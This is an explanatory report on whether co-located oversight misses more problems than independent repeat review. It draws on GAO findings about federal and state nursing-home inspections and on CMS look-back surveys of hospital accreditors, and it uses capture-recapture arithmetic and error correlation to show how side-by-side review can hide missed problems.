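# Does co-located oversight miss more problems than independent review?

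## What co-located review is, and how missed problems are counted

In co-located review, a reviewer checks an organisation's work in the same place and at the same time as its staff do it. A government auditor with a desk inside a weapons factory does this, as does a federal inspector who accompanies a state inspector round a nursing home. The alternative is independent repeat review, in which a separate team examines the same thing again without working with the first team, so the two sets of findings can be compared. Regulators have used both for decades. AI companies and their overseers now face the same choice, because outsiders can test a model with the company's staff or apart from them. Most of the experience comes from older industries, and in *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) looked there for lessons on auditing algorithms.

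In *Auditing of AI*, Mökander (2023) defines an audit in the broadest sense as an independent examination of an entity by someone who then gives an opinion on it. Raji and colleagues describe the convention of classifying audits by who carries them out. In a first-party audit, a company checks its own products. In a second-party audit, a contract partner or someone the partner hires checks them. In a third-party audit, an ostensibly independent body does. Co-location concerns where and when reviewers work, not who pays them. For example, a consultant on the company's payroll may never visit the plant where a government inspector works every day.

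### The forms it takes

In an accompanied review, an overseer watches front-line inspectors while they inspect. For example, a senior examiner may sit in the back of the car during a driving test to judge the examiner, not the learner. The best-documented official example comes from American nursing homes. The Health Care Financing Administration (HCFA), the federal agency then in charge of Medicare, sent one or two of its own surveyors along with state surveyors. According to *Nursing Home Care* (1999), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the federal surveyors watched, gave spoken feedback and later sent state managers a written rating. In industrial certification, the same practice is called "witnessing". The ISO/IAF Accreditation Auditing Practices Group's *The Witnessing of CAB Audits by an Accreditation Body* (2011) describes how an accreditation body goes on site to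 watch a certifier's auditors at work on a client.

A resident inspector normally works at the audited firm's site. On a large building project, the client may keep a supervisor on site who sees the concrete go in before anyone covers it up. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has kept resident inspectors at nuclear power plants since the late 1970s. Each plant has at least two, who visit control rooms, read operators' logbooks and watch the operators work.

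Joint review goes further because outsiders and the audited party's staff do the testing together. For example, a house buyer's surveyor and the seller's builder might go round the house together, lift the same floorboards and write one list of faults. By 1998, HCFA's regional offices had a version of this, which GAO describes as "participatory" surveys, in which federal surveyors joined the state team.

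Independent repeat review is like a second medical opinion from a doctor who has not seen the first doctor's diagnosis. In HCFA's version, called the comparative survey, a federal team surveyed the whole nursing home after the state had finished, then compared its results with the state's.

In practice, the forms of co-located review overlap, because an observer can begin to share the work. From 1992 until mid-1995, HCFA's observers said nothing to the state surveyors until the last day of the survey. From mid-1995 on, they talked to the surveyors throughout and trained them on the spot. GAO reports that in one Florida survey in October 1998, the federal surveyors had to step in because the state team had picked its sample of residents wrongly.

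### Two audited layers

A nuclear plant's resident inspectors check the firm directly, so there is one audited party. Nursing home oversight has two, because the state agency inspects the home and the federal agency checks whether the state agency inspects well. Certification works the same way, since the certifier checks the factory and the accreditation body checks the certifier.

"Detection" means different things for front-line inspectors and overseers. An inspector detects a problem in the facility, such as a resident's untreated pressure sore, while an overseer detects that the inspector missed it. An overseer can also do the first without the second. If she stands beside the inspector and points out the sore, it goes into the report and the home has to treat it, but she learns much less about what the inspector would have found alone.

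A repeat team may find a sore that the inspector did not report, but the sore may have developed after the inspector's visit. GAO's *Nursing Homes* (2008) describes how the federal agency, by then renamed the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, dealt with this. From fiscal year 2002, when only the federal surveyors had cited a problem, they had to answer yes or no to whether the state team should have cited it on the evidence available at the time. The answer would be no if the problem involved a resident who had not yet moved in. From here on, this report uses "missed problem" in a similar sense, to mean a problem that was present at the time of a review and that the review did not report. Inspectors can also report a problem but grade it too leniently. GAO counts both errors as understatement, but only an omission counts as a miss here.

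### Why a count of findings is not enough

An inspector who reports ten problems may have found all there were or missed forty others, and the report would look the same. In the late 1990s, some states found serious deficiencies in 8 to 13 percent of their nursing-home surveys and others in more than half. GAO pointed out that HCFA could not tell how much of the difference came from the homes and how much from the inspectors. Similarly, if findings fall after a firm gets a resident inspector, the plant may have become safer or the inspector more forgiving.

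Counting the problems a review missed requires an estimate of how many there were in total. Ecologists developed a way to estimate animal populations by marking and releasing one catch, then checking what share of a second catch is marked. Epidemiologists use the same arithmetic on pairs of registers, as *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* does. *Context Engineering* (2026) credits Eick and colleagues with bringing the method to software inspection, where the defect lists of two independent reviewers serve as the two catches.

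Take a facility with 20 problems, a number that nobody on the spot knows. Reviewer A finds 12. Reviewer B, working alone, finds 10, and 6 of those are also on A's list. So A caught 60 percent of the problems that B turned up. If B's finds are a fair sample of everything there, A caught about 60 percent of everything, and since A's list has 12 items, everything comes to 20. In general:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

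Here N is the estimated total, n₁ is the number A found, n₂ is the number B found, and m is the number both found. The estimate is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20, which is correct. Together the reviewers found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 problems and missed 4.

In the co-located version of this example, B walks round with A and follows up A's leads. B still finds 10 problems, but 9 of them are on A's list, so the estimated total drops to 12 × 10 / 9, or about 13. Together they have found 13 of the 20 problems and missed 7, but the review looks almost complete because the estimate is also about 13.

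*Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) explains that, to software engineers who use the method, many defects on more than one list suggest that few remain. This inference is sound only if the reviewers worked independently. The same problem affects disease registers. When a case on one register is more likely to be on the other as well, the estimated total is too small and the registers look more complete than they are. *Completeness of hepatitis, brucellosis, syphilis, measles and HIV/AIDS surveillance in Izmir, Turkey* describes this bias.

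The three counts don't reveal the error, because a facility with 13 problems and two excellent reviewers would produce about the same 12, 10 and 9. *Generating contingency tables with fixed marginal probabilities and dependence structures* (2023) says the independence assumption is impossible to verify from such data, and concludes that the two lists have to be designed to create the conditions for independence. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends adding at least one more source, since dependence between two lists can't be detected from those lists alone.

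One such design comes from disease monitoring. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (2025) shows that the first list can be highly unrepresentative, provided that the second comes from a random sample drawn without regard to the first. *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) adds that the sample should be drawn only after the first round has closed, so that it cannot affect who takes part in that round. A repeat inspection can copy both features if the new team picks its own rooms and records after the old team has left. The copy is still imperfect because problems that were easy for the first team to spot are also easier for the second, whereas a laboratory test result does not depend on how easy a case was to spot the first time.

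The set of problems must also stay the same between the two visits, which is a real worry in a nursing home, where residents arrive, leave and fall ill. Someone must be able to tell when an entry on A's list and an entry on B's list describe the same problem. The estimate is also noisy when the numbers are small. If A found 12 of the 20 problems at random and B found 10, the overlap would be 5 or 7 nearly half the time, and the estimate would then be 24 or 17. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* gives four inspectors as the minimum for usable estimates, and few regulators would pay for that many.

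### The chance that both reviewers miss a problem

The same idea can be put as a probability. Let p be the chance that A misses a given problem and q the chance that B misses it. If their misses have nothing to do with each other, the chance that both miss it is p times q. If their misses are related, a further term comes in:

chance that both miss = pq + ρ√(p(1−p)q(1−q))

The symbol ρ (rho) is the correlation between A's misses and B's. It is 0 when the misses are unrelated, positive when the two tend to overlook the same problems, and negative when each tends to catch what the other overlooks. The terms 1−p and 1−q are the chances that A and B, respectively, find the problem. Multiplying ρ by the square root turns the correlation into an amount of probability that can be added to pq. Medical statisticians use this sum to calculate how often two tests both miss a sick patient. *Meta-analysis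 of dichotomous and ordinal tests without a gold standard* (2021) writes the whole term after the plus sign as the covariance of the two tests.

In the example, A misses 8 of 20 problems, so p is 0.4, and B misses 10, so q is 0.5. If ρ is 0, both miss a given problem with probability 0.2, or 4 problems in 20. For both to miss the same 7 problems, ρ has to be about 0.61. Throughout the table, A finds 12 problems and B finds 10, and only the overlap changes.

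| Found by both | Estimated total | Found by at least one | Missed, going by the estimate | Missed in fact | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30 | 18 | 12 | 2 | −0.41 |
| 6 | 20 | 16 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 13.3 | 13 | 0.3 | 7 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 8 | 0.82 |

The bottom row is the worst case. B adds nothing to A's list, and the estimate puts the number of missed problems at zero.

Reviewers who never meet can still miss the same problems. *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2016) explains that two medical tests may miss the same cases because they rest on a similar biological basis or because both detect severe cases more easily than mild ones. Similarly, inspectors with the same training and checklist can miss the same problems. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) compared programs that AI agents had written separately, using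 a coefficient that works like ρ, and found that they did not fail independently. Misses can also be negatively correlated. Two tests that detect different groups of patients each catch cases the other misses, and an accountant and an engineer who inspect the same factory might do the same.

People who see each other's leads have one more reason to look in the same places. Even so, a joint team may have a low ρ, and a separate repeat team may have one above zero.

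### What working side by side may change

Shared misses are only one consideration, and some others favour co-location, mainly access to evidence. Mökander notes that safety auditors depend on the active cooperation of the people they audit and often struggle to get the evidence they need. A reviewer who works in the building every day should struggle less.

A repeat team may, however, have more control over scope, because it can choose what to examine if it has the legal power to get in. A host can influence which rooms, records or shifts a visitor sees without lying, and a joint team has to agree on what to test.

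Resident inspectors also get to know plant staff over the years, which may help them understand the plant but may make them slower to report its problems. To reduce this risk, the NRC discourages them from social activities that involve plant employees, requires them to disclose any earlier relationships with plant staff, and limits each posting to seven years.

The last is attention under observation, usually discussed as the Hawthorne effect, in which people change their behaviour because they know someone is observing them. The name comes from a Western Electric telephone factory at Hawthorne, near Chicago, where researchers between 1924 and 1933 saw output rise in a group of workers under unusually close supervision. Scholars have disputed those studies ever since. *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* covered 19 studies designed to look for such an effect. Most gave some evidence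 of one, but they differed too much to support confident claims about its size, its causes or the conditions that produce it. Berkhout, Berbra and colleagues (2022) took up the subject after flu vaccination rose in both arms of their trial of waiting-room posters while public health data pointed to a fall. In *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care*, they found that the literature often left the term undefined or defined it unclearly.

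For inspections, the effect bears on two separate questions: how many problems inspectors find when an overseer is present, and how many they find on other days. A state surveyor who takes more care because a federal surveyor is watching may well miss fewer problems that day, but that extra care also leads the federal surveyor to overestimate the quality of the state's usual work. The gap between watched and unwatched days should be widest where an overseer visits only occasionally, and narrower at a nuclear plant, where the inspectors are present all week and also come at night and on weekends.

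## Nursing homes: federal inspectors beside state inspectors

In 1999, more than 17,000 American nursing homes took payments from Medicare or Medicaid, the public programmes that mainly cover older people and people on low incomes. About 1.6 million people lived in these homes, and the federal government expected to pay them $39 billion that year. A home had to meet federal standards to get the money, but HCFA, the federal agency in charge, contracted with the states to do most of the checking. A team of state inspectors (officially "surveyors") spent several days in each home at least once every 15 months.

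The inspectors write up each breach of the standards as a "deficiency" and grade it by the harm it caused or could cause. A home whose deficiencies could cause only minimal harm still counts as compliant. The next grade covers problems that could cause more than minimal harm, such as a home stopping its monthly reviews of residents' drugs. The top two grades, which GAO calls serious deficiencies, are actual harm and "immediate jeopardy", which means death or serious injury, or the risk of it.

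HCFA also had to check the state agencies. A 1987 law required it to survey at least 5 percent of each state's homes every year, and no fewer than five, within two months of the state's own survey. This came to 895 surveys in fiscal 1999. HCFA had 122 inspectors to do them, while Texas alone had 402 state inspectors.

### From repeat surveys to accompanied ones

Until 1992, HCFA did only repeat surveys. It then began to replace them with accompanied surveys, and GAO found in 1999 that HCFA's documents gave four reasons. A home could change between the two visits, which made the results hard to compare. Two full surveys in quick succession strained the home. State inspectors no longer remembered the details of their own survey by the time they got the federal feedback. Repeat surveys also took a lot of staff time.

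The first of these reasons is a real measurement problem, and the other three are about cost, convenience and training. None of the four is that accompanied surveys caught more of what the states missed. An agency that mainly wanted to train state inspectors could reasonably have made the same choice.

By the autumn of 1998, repeat surveys had become rare, with only 21 nationwide over the previous two years. HCFA then started a programme that required a few more. It called for at least one repeat survey a year in states with fewer than 200 homes, two in states with 200 to 599, and three in larger states. Repeat surveys made up about 10 percent of the federal checks, and accompanied surveys made up the rest.

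The small number of repeat surveys also weakened HCFA's power over the states. HCFA could cut a state's inspection funding for missing deficiencies only if its findings differed from the state's by more than 20 percent in at least three of the last four quarters, and the state then failed to correct the problem within two more quarters. Only repeat surveys could measure that difference, and in 43 states and the District of Columbia HCFA required only one or two a year, too few to cover three quarters. HCFA had cut a state's funding once, after California refused to follow the federal rules for surveys in 1990 and 1991.

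HCFA had loosened another check in 1996. Its regional staff used to visit state agencies and read their complaint files, but under the new system the states assessed themselves on complaint handling and six other standards. Michigan reported that it believed it was handling complaints on time. When GAO looked at the state's files, it found more than 100 complaints still uninvestigated weeks or months after they came in.

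### The 1999 comparison

The new programme gave GAO two sets of results from almost the same period. HCFA completed 64 repeat surveys between October 1998 and July 1999, and in 44 of them (69 percent) the federal team found a more serious deficiency than the state team had. Of the 631 accompanied surveys it completed between October 1998 and August 1999, only 8 (1 percent) turned up a more serious deficiency than the state team had found, and all 8 were in HCFA's Kansas City region.

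GAO's example of a repeat survey is a Missouri home that a federal team inspected in November 1998, about six weeks after the state did. The team found 24 deficiencies that HCFA believed the state inspectors should have found but missed. One was the home's failure to properly assess the nutrition of six residents, several of whom had lost a lot of weight. One man had lost 19 percent of his weight between June and October. He weighed 93 pounds, and his minimum acceptable weight was 108. He had also developed two moderately severe pressure sores within four months of moving in, which the home was treating with a cream that its manufacturer said was for preventing irritation, not healing sores.

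Much of this must have been visible to the state team, since a man who loses a fifth of his weight between June and October is already getting thin by late September.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

The 69 percent and 1 percent figures don't measure the same thing. In a repeat survey, the federal team inspected the whole home. In an accompanied survey, federal staff generally had to watch only two of eight tasks: the review of residents' care and quality of life, and the writing of the final statement of deficiencies. They could skip, for example, the first tour of the home or the meeting where the state team decided what its evidence showed. One federal inspector sometimes had to watch three state inspectors at once, though those who did the job told GAO they could usually watch no more than two. HCFA officials said they had not designed accompanied surveys to find every deficiency.

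An accompanied survey also produces no separate federal list of deficiencies. Nine of HCFA's ten regional offices told GAO that these surveys let them help state inspectors find deficiencies the state might otherwise have missed. When that happens, the survey counts as one in which federal staff found nothing worse. The count of 8 in 631 would therefore be low if state teams missed very little while being watched, if the observers noticed very little, or if the observers noticed many omissions and corrected them on the spot. The same problem arises with the two reviewers who walk round together and end up with nearly the same list.

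The 1 percent figure also relies on what HCFA officials told GAO. The database for accompanied surveys could not produce usable reports at the time because technical faults had kept the regions from entering results for several months.

The main problem with the 69 percent figure is the delay between surveys. The repeat surveys began an average of 33 days after the state's survey. Seven started within 10 days and five after more than 60. Residents, staff and even owners can change in a month, so some of the more serious deficiencies may have been new. The delay can also hide deficiencies the state missed, since the home has time to correct them before federal inspectors arrive. State and federal inspectors told GAO that a repeat survey works best if it starts immediately, even the day after the state team leaves.

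The delay is unlikely to explain the whole gap. For the repeat surveys to match the 1 percent, 43 of the 44 homes would have to have got worse after the state team left. Some of them probably had, though. GAO later looked at 71 deficiencies from fiscal 2002 to 2007 that federal teams had graded as serious and state teams had graded lower. Federal inspectors commented that the state's grade had been too low in 27 cases and right for conditions at the time in 22, while the other 22 cases were unclear. If the 44 homes of 1999 split in the same proportion as the clear cases, the states were at fault in about 24 of them, or 38 percent of the 64 surveys. This estimate is rough, because the later cases were about grading and came from other years, but it is far above 1 percent.

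HCFA also did not assign homes to the two kinds of survey at random. It suggested that the regions do repeat surveys in homes where the state had found nothing serious. Any serious problem found in such a home is worse than what the state found, which pushes the 69 percent up. Only four of the ten regions said they routinely followed the suggestion. Others picked homes with a record of serious problems, where it is harder to find something worse than the state did, which pushes the figure down. For accompanied surveys, the regions were supposed to choose homes by type, size and location, among other things. The published totals do not show the net effect of these choices.

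The federal teams also looked at different residents, since surveyors examine only a sample of the people in a home. The Kansas City region tried to include half of the state's sample in its own, while the Atlanta region did not try to include any, reasoning that a widespread problem would show up in any sample. If a federal team finds a sore on someone the state team never examined, the state did miss it, but the reason may be bad luck in sampling rather than carelessness.

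Finally, the federal teams could know the state's findings before they started. HCFA told GAO that in future it wanted to wait at least two weeks before sending a team, because it planned to concentrate on homes where the state had found no deficiencies, and the state's results often took that long. GAO objected that this focus would leave out more than two-thirds of homes. It added that a team without the state's results might be less biased.

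### Kansas City

Federal observers were present in every region, but those in the Kansas City region did more. The region told GAO that its staff carried out all eight tasks during an accompanied survey, and that federal inspectors who do this can find deficiencies that the state team misses.

GAO doesn't say how many accompanied surveys the Kansas City region had completed, but its quota for the year works out to about 76. By August, the regions nationwide had done 631 of about 805, and at that pace Kansas City would have done about 60. Eight of 60 is roughly 13 percent, while the other nine regions had none.

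So an observer's presence does not by itself prevent a federal inspector from finding what the state team missed. Much seems to depend on whether the observer also has the job of inspecting. Time alone doesn't seem to explain it, because Kansas City spent an average of 51 hours on each accompanied survey, against 52 nationally. The Chicago region spent 71 hours and found nothing more serious than its states had. (One HCFA official thought that the regions might simply count their hours differently.)

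Another possible explanation is that the state inspectors in this region missed more to begin with. The region includes Missouri, which nearly a decade later was still among the states with the highest share of missed serious deficiencies. Eight cases from one region are too few to show which explanation is right. Even 13 percent is far below 69 percent, so the extra tasks, if they helped, closed only a small part of the gap.

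### What being watched may have changed

GAO also objected that state inspectors might work better than usual during accompanied surveys because they knew they were being watched (the Hawthorne effect), so HCFA might not be rating their usual work. This objection would hold even if observers watched all eight tasks. GAO considered it a weakness in the survey's design, unlike the broken database or the late feedback, which HCFA could fix.

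GAO did not measure the effect in 1999 but reasoned that it was likely. HCFA's results are consistent with that reasoning but don't prove it, because an observer with a limited task would have found few problems even without the effect.

Inspectors may miss fewer problems while they are being watched, especially if the observer also prompts them, and this would benefit the home's residents. An accompanied survey could therefore be a good inspection of the home even if it is a poor test of the inspectors.

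However, the benefit reached few homes. HCFA's quota for fiscal 1999 was about 800 accompanied surveys, fewer than one for every 20 homes. At all the other homes, nobody was watching the inspectors, and HCFA might be overrating their usual work. The benefit would reach more homes if inspectors kept applying what they learned from the observers, but GAO's 1999 figures don't show whether they did. In Tennessee, the observers had not spread their visits well for this purpose. They had reviewed 7 of the same 20 inspectors two or three times and had never reviewed more than two-thirds of the state's inspectors.

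State inspectors still made mistakes while being watched. In March 1999, federal observers in Florida saw them accept nursing home staff's explanations for apparent failings too quickly. An observer can see how a problem came to be left off the inspectors' list, whereas a repeat survey can show only that it is missing.

It is less certain that observers tell inspectors plainly what they think of the survey. In three of the four states that GAO visited, inspectors and their managers sometimes waited three to five months for written feedback. Some were surprised that it was much more critical than what the observers had told them in person. People are naturally gentler with someone they have just spent several days with, so spoken feedback may understate what the observer thought. The delays also defeated one purpose of HCFA's switch, which was to give feedback while inspectors still remembered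 the survey.

A decade later, in a November 2009 report, GAO came closer to a measurement. It looked at homes where federal teams had accompanied state inspectors to assess them between fiscal 2002 and 2007, and compared those surveys with the state's standard ones. In a third of the homes, the standard surveys had fewer serious deficiencies on average than the accompanied ones, and the difference in that group was 83 percent.

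GAO's 83 percent, though large, is weak evidence of the size of any Hawthorne effect, because it covers only the homes where accompanied surveys had come out ahead. GAO gave no such figure for the other two-thirds. Suppose a hundred people each toss a coin ten times with each hand, and we look only at those who got more heads with the left. In that group, the left hand will look much better, even though the choice of hand makes no difference.

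The one-third figure is more useful. In those years, states cited serious deficiencies in about 16 to 20 percent of homes a year. An accompanied survey can find more serious deficiencies than the survey it is compared with only if it finds at least one. If watching had no effect, and federal teams had visited a typical mix of homes once each, accompanied surveys should have found more in about a fifth of homes at most, which is clearly less than a third.

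This is some evidence that teams found more problems when a federal inspector was there. It does not show whether the state inspectors were more careful or the observer helped them. The difference could also have arisen if CMS (formerly HCFA) sent observers to worse homes than average, or went to some homes several times.

### Repeat surveys from 2002 to 2008

CMS did more repeat surveys in the 2000s. From fiscal 2002 through 2007, federal teams carried out 976 repeat surveys and 4,023 accompanied surveys, raising the repeat share from about 10 percent to 20 percent. CMS also addressed several weaknesses that GAO had identified in 1999. Federal teams now had to start within 30 working days and include at least half of the residents the state had sampled. The share of repeat surveys that met the resident requirement rose from 13 percent in fiscal 2002 to 78 percent over the next five years.

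CMS also told the regions to send as many inspectors as the state had sent. Without this rule, a federal team might find more problems only because it did more work. In fiscal 2007, the state teams were slightly larger and the federal teams stayed slightly longer, so the total effort was almost equal, at 12.6 inspector-days for the state and 12.9 for the federal team.

Under these better conditions, GAO found that 142 of the 976 repeat surveys, about 15 percent, exposed at least one serious deficiency that state inspectors had missed. Most of these deficiencies involved basic care, such as preventing pressure sores and ensuring that residents ate and drank enough. A much larger share of repeat surveys, about 70 percent, exposed at least one missed deficiency that could do more than minimal harm.

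The 69 percent reported in 1999 and the later 15 percent measure different things, so the drop does not show that state inspectors improved. The 1999 figure counted any repeat survey that found a more serious deficiency than the state had, whatever its grade and whether or not it was there when the state team visited. The later figure counts only deficiencies in the top two grades that the federal team judged the state should have cited on the evidence it had.

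The federal inspectors made that judgement themselves, and they might be inclined to favour their own findings. Most regional offices said that state teams generally accepted the results, but CMS did not set up a formal way to dispute them until October 2007. The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes CMS, argued in its reply to GAO that two competent teams will never produce identical lists, and that nobody had worked out how much disagreement is normal. This matters more for the 70 percent figure than for the 15 percent figure, because people are more likely to disagree about possible harm than about actual harm.

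The department also pointed out that repeat surveys don't reveal mistakes caused by unclear federal rules, because state and federal inspectors will both misread the rules. Its example was citations for giving residents unnecessary drugs, which appeared in 13 or 14 percent of surveys from 2000 to 2006. After CMS issued clearer guidance and training in late 2006, the share rose to 18 percent in 2007. The department's explanation, that inspectors now understood the rules better, is more likely than a rise in overmedication that year. If the department is right, inspectors had been missing some of these problems for years, and a federal team with the same guidance would often have missed them too.

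GAO replied that federal teams seemed to understand the rules better because they kept finding serious deficiencies that the states had missed. Even if they do, they can still miss some of the same deficiencies as the states. The 15 percent figure is therefore more likely to underestimate than overestimate how often these state surveys missed something serious.

In April 2010, GAO added the figures for fiscal 2008, when the share of repeat surveys that exposed a missed serious deficiency fell to 12.3 percent, from a corrected 14.7 percent the year before. GAO thought it unclear whether the improvement would last. Its caution was justified because CMS did only about 160 repeat surveys a year. If the true rate had stayed at 14 percent throughout, chance could easily have moved the yearly figure anywhere between 9 and 19 percent. The figures from 2002 to 2008 all lay between 11.1 and 17.5 percent.

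In 161 of 1,139 repeat surveys over the seven years, federal inspectors found a serious deficiency that state inspectors had missed. CMS had not chosen the homes at random, so GAO warned against applying this rate to all state surveys. The figures are also too old to show how well state inspectors perform in 2026 or which mix of checks CMS now uses to assess them.

### What the observers learned about inspectors' skills

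In accompanied surveys, federal observers rated each state team in six areas on a five-step scale. Two of the areas bear directly on missed problems: how well the team investigated and how well it judged what counted as a deficiency. From fiscal 2002 through 2007, 7.7 percent of teams were rated below satisfactory on investigation and 9.2 percent on judging deficiencies.

If these ratings are informative, they should be worse in states where repeat surveys find more missed deficiencies. The table shows the nine states that GAO singled out in 2008 because at least a quarter of repeat surveys there found missed serious deficiencies. It includes GAO's later correction for New Mexico.

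| State | Repeat surveys that exposed a missed serious deficiency | Watched teams below satisfactory on investigation | Watched teams below satisfactory on deciding about deficiencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina | 33.3% | 14.3% | 22.9% |
| South Dakota | 33.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Wyoming | 33.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Oklahoma | 30.0% | 12.1% | 16.5% |
| Missouri | 28.6% | 17.6% | 22.1% |
| Alabama | 27.8% | 20.0% | 22.7% |
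| Arizona | 26.7% | 7.4% | 15.4% |
| Tennessee | 26.3% | 14.6% | 20.7% |
| New Mexico | 25.0% | 26.3% | 31.6% |
| All states | 14.4% | 7.7% | 9.2% |

In six of the nine, the ratings were worse than the national average in both areas. Observers could evidently see some of the weakness even when inspectors were being more careful than usual because they were being watched. This is the best evidence in the GAO reports that an overseer can learn something about missed problems from accompanied surveys.

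Wyoming and South Dakota are the exceptions. In Wyoming, 4 of 12 repeat surveys found a serious deficiency that state inspectors had missed, yet no team scored below satisfactory in either area in 18 accompanied surveys. GAO noted that because the state is so small, both kinds of survey had probably covered the same inspectors.

Part of this may be luck. A state that missed problems at the national rate would still have 4 or more misses in 12 about one time in twelve, so a few of the fifty states would do so by chance. But the federal office in Denver was responsible for both states, and luck can't explain its ratings. In 140 accompanied surveys, it rated only one team below satisfactory at deciding about deficiencies. At the national rate, it would have rated about 13 that low. The next most lenient office, Chicago, gave such ratings to 3.3 percent of its teams.

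The Denver office did report missed problems when it repeated a survey. It seems to have been lenient mainly when its staff worked alongside the people they were rating, though the state inspectors may also have been more careful then. CMS could have checked by comparing the two sets of results, but in 2008 it told GAO that it had no plans to do so. It agreed to start after GAO recommended the comparison.

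### Why inspectors missed problems

For its 2009 report, GAO sent questionnaires to every eligible nursing-home inspector in the country and to the directors of the state agencies. Of the inspectors, 2,340 (61 percent) replied, as did 50 directors. GAO then compared the nine states with the most missed serious deficiencies to the ten with the fewest.

Nearly half of the inspectors (46 percent) said that weaknesses in the survey method led to missed or wrongly identified deficiencies, and both inspectors and directors said there were too many tasks to get through. Some also complained about the guidance, which ran to more than 50 pages for each of two standards. Directors in several states found the definition of "actual harm" confusing. One said it was unclear whether dehydration counted if a hospital had since reversed it.

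Staffing was a bigger problem in the states that missed more. On average, 24 percent of their inspector posts were vacant and 38 percent of their inspectors had less than two years' experience. In the states that missed least, the figures were 12 percent and 25 percent. Virginia's director said that nursing homes hired inspectors away once the state had trained them. One inspector with three years in the job wrote that they probably overlooked things because they had so little time for each survey.

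Some inspectors described pressure not to report what they had found. In five states, 40 percent of inspectors said their agency had at least one practice of not citing certain deficiencies. In four states, more than 40 percent said the informal appeals process put operators' concerns ahead of residents' welfare. Directors in seven states said pressure from the industry or from legislators might have compromised their surveys.

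A home can also prepare if it can guess when the inspectors will come. GAO judged that 29 percent of the states' most recent surveys were predictable from their timing alone.

These are opinions, and GAO did not test how much each cause contributed, but they suggest which causes an observer is likely to notice. Inexperience is visible to an observer, and the ratings support this. In the states that missed the most, observers rated 12 percent of teams below satisfactory on investigation and 17 percent on deciding about deficiencies, compared with 4 percent on both in the states that missed the least. A staff shortage is harder to see on a day when a federal inspector is there to help. An unwritten rule against citing certain problems is even harder to see, because a state team would have good reason not to apply it in front of a federal inspector.

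## Hospital accreditation: repeat inspections replaced by side-by-side observation

American hospitals must also meet federal standards before Medicare will pay them, but the government does not routinely inspect most of them. A hospital can instead choose a private accreditor that CMS has approved, and if it passes the accreditor's survey, CMS "deems" it to meet Medicare's standards. Hospices, home health agencies and several other provider types have the same choice, but nursing homes do not. According to CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025), nine accreditors covered 15,143 facilities in fiscal 2021, including 82 percent of the hospitals in Medicare. The largest, the Joint Commission, covered more than 2,900 hospitals. Accreditors survey each facility without warning at least once every three years.

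Facilities pay the accreditors that inspect them. Some accreditors have also sold advice to the hospitals they inspect, including mock surveys as practice for the real one. CMS began an investigation after the *Wall Street Journal* raised concerns in 2017. From June 2027, an accreditor may not sell such services to a facility before its first survey or in the 12 months before its next one. Facilities will still pay for accreditation, so an accreditor that finds more problems than its rivals may lose customers. CMS therefore has good reason to check how much accreditors miss.

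### The second survey within 60 days

Until 2020, CMS checked accreditors' surveys with repeat surveys, which it calls "look-back" surveys. Inspectors from the state agencies that also inspect nursing homes surveyed the whole facility again within 60 days of the accreditor's survey. They did not know what the accreditor had found, which made the check more independent than the federal repeat surveys of nursing homes in 1999, when the federal team could see the state's findings before it started.

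If the state team found a serious deficiency on the second visit, CMS withdrew the hospital's deemed status and put it under state supervision until it complied.

Congress first required checks on the Joint Commission's hospital surveys in 1972. CMS extended repeat surveys to other kinds of facility starting in 2007, and the yearly number rose from 90 to a peak of 373 in 2016. State teams did 315 in fiscal 2019, revisiting only 3 percent of accredited hospitals and 1 percent of accredited hospices.

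CMS summed up the results in a "disparity rate":

disparity rate = surveys in which the accreditor missed a serious deficiency ÷ all repeat surveys

A serious deficiency is one that substantially limits a facility's ability to give adequate care, or that harms patients' health or safety. In CMS's example, state teams do 77 repeat surveys and in 12 of them find a serious deficiency that the accreditor missed. The disparity rate is 12 divided by all 77 surveys, including those that found nothing serious, or 16 percent.

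The rate counts only deficiencies for which the accreditor reported nothing comparable. An accreditor that reported a comparable deficiency gets credit even if it graded the problem as minor.

The latest published rates are for fiscal 2019 and the first five months of fiscal 2020. CMS suspended the repeat surveys on March 4, 2020, because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and did not bring them back.

| Type of facility | Repeat surveys, fiscal 2019 | State found a serious deficiency | Accreditor missed at least one | Disparity rate, fiscal 2019 | Disparity rate, October 2019 to March 2020 (surveys) |
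|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 99 | 48 | 42 | 42% | 45% (40) |
| Psychiatric hospitals | 20 | 12 | 9 | 45% | 100% (5) |
| Critical access hospitals (small, mostly rural) | 13 | 7 | 6 | 46% | 42% (12) |
| Home health agencies | 84 | 8 | 7 | 8% | 12% (33) |
| Hospices | 32 | 6 | 6 | 19% | 20% (15) |
| Outpatient surgery centres | 67 | 26 | 23 | 34% | 18% (28) |

In the later period, state teams also surveyed eight rural health clinics and two outpatient therapy providers and found nothing serious in any of them.

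### How to read the disparity rate

Accreditors had missed something in 88 percent of the facilities where state teams found serious deficiencies, both for hospitals (42 of 48) and for home health agencies (7 of 8). The table shows a much lower disparity rate for home health agencies because state teams found serious deficiencies in only 8 of the 84 agencies, a far smaller share than in hospitals. CMS explains that many serious deficiencies concern the building, especially fire safety, and that home health agencies treat people in their own homes.

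In fiscal 2019, the state found serious deficiencies in 107 facilities across all six types, and the accreditors had missed at least one serious deficiency in 93 of them.

The measure counts a miss whenever an accreditor failed to report even one serious deficiency that the state team found, so the 87 percent figure does not mean that accreditors miss 87 percent of serious problems. Suppose a hospital has four serious deficiencies, the state finds them all, and the accreditor has an 80 percent chance of finding each. The chance that the accreditor misses at least one is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59 percent.

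For example, the psychiatric hospitals' rate for early fiscal 2020 was 100 percent, even though the Joint Commission had reported some of the same problems as the state in all five hospitals. CMS lists four requirements that contributed most to the rate. State teams cited them 16 times, and the Joint Commission had missed 10 of the 16.

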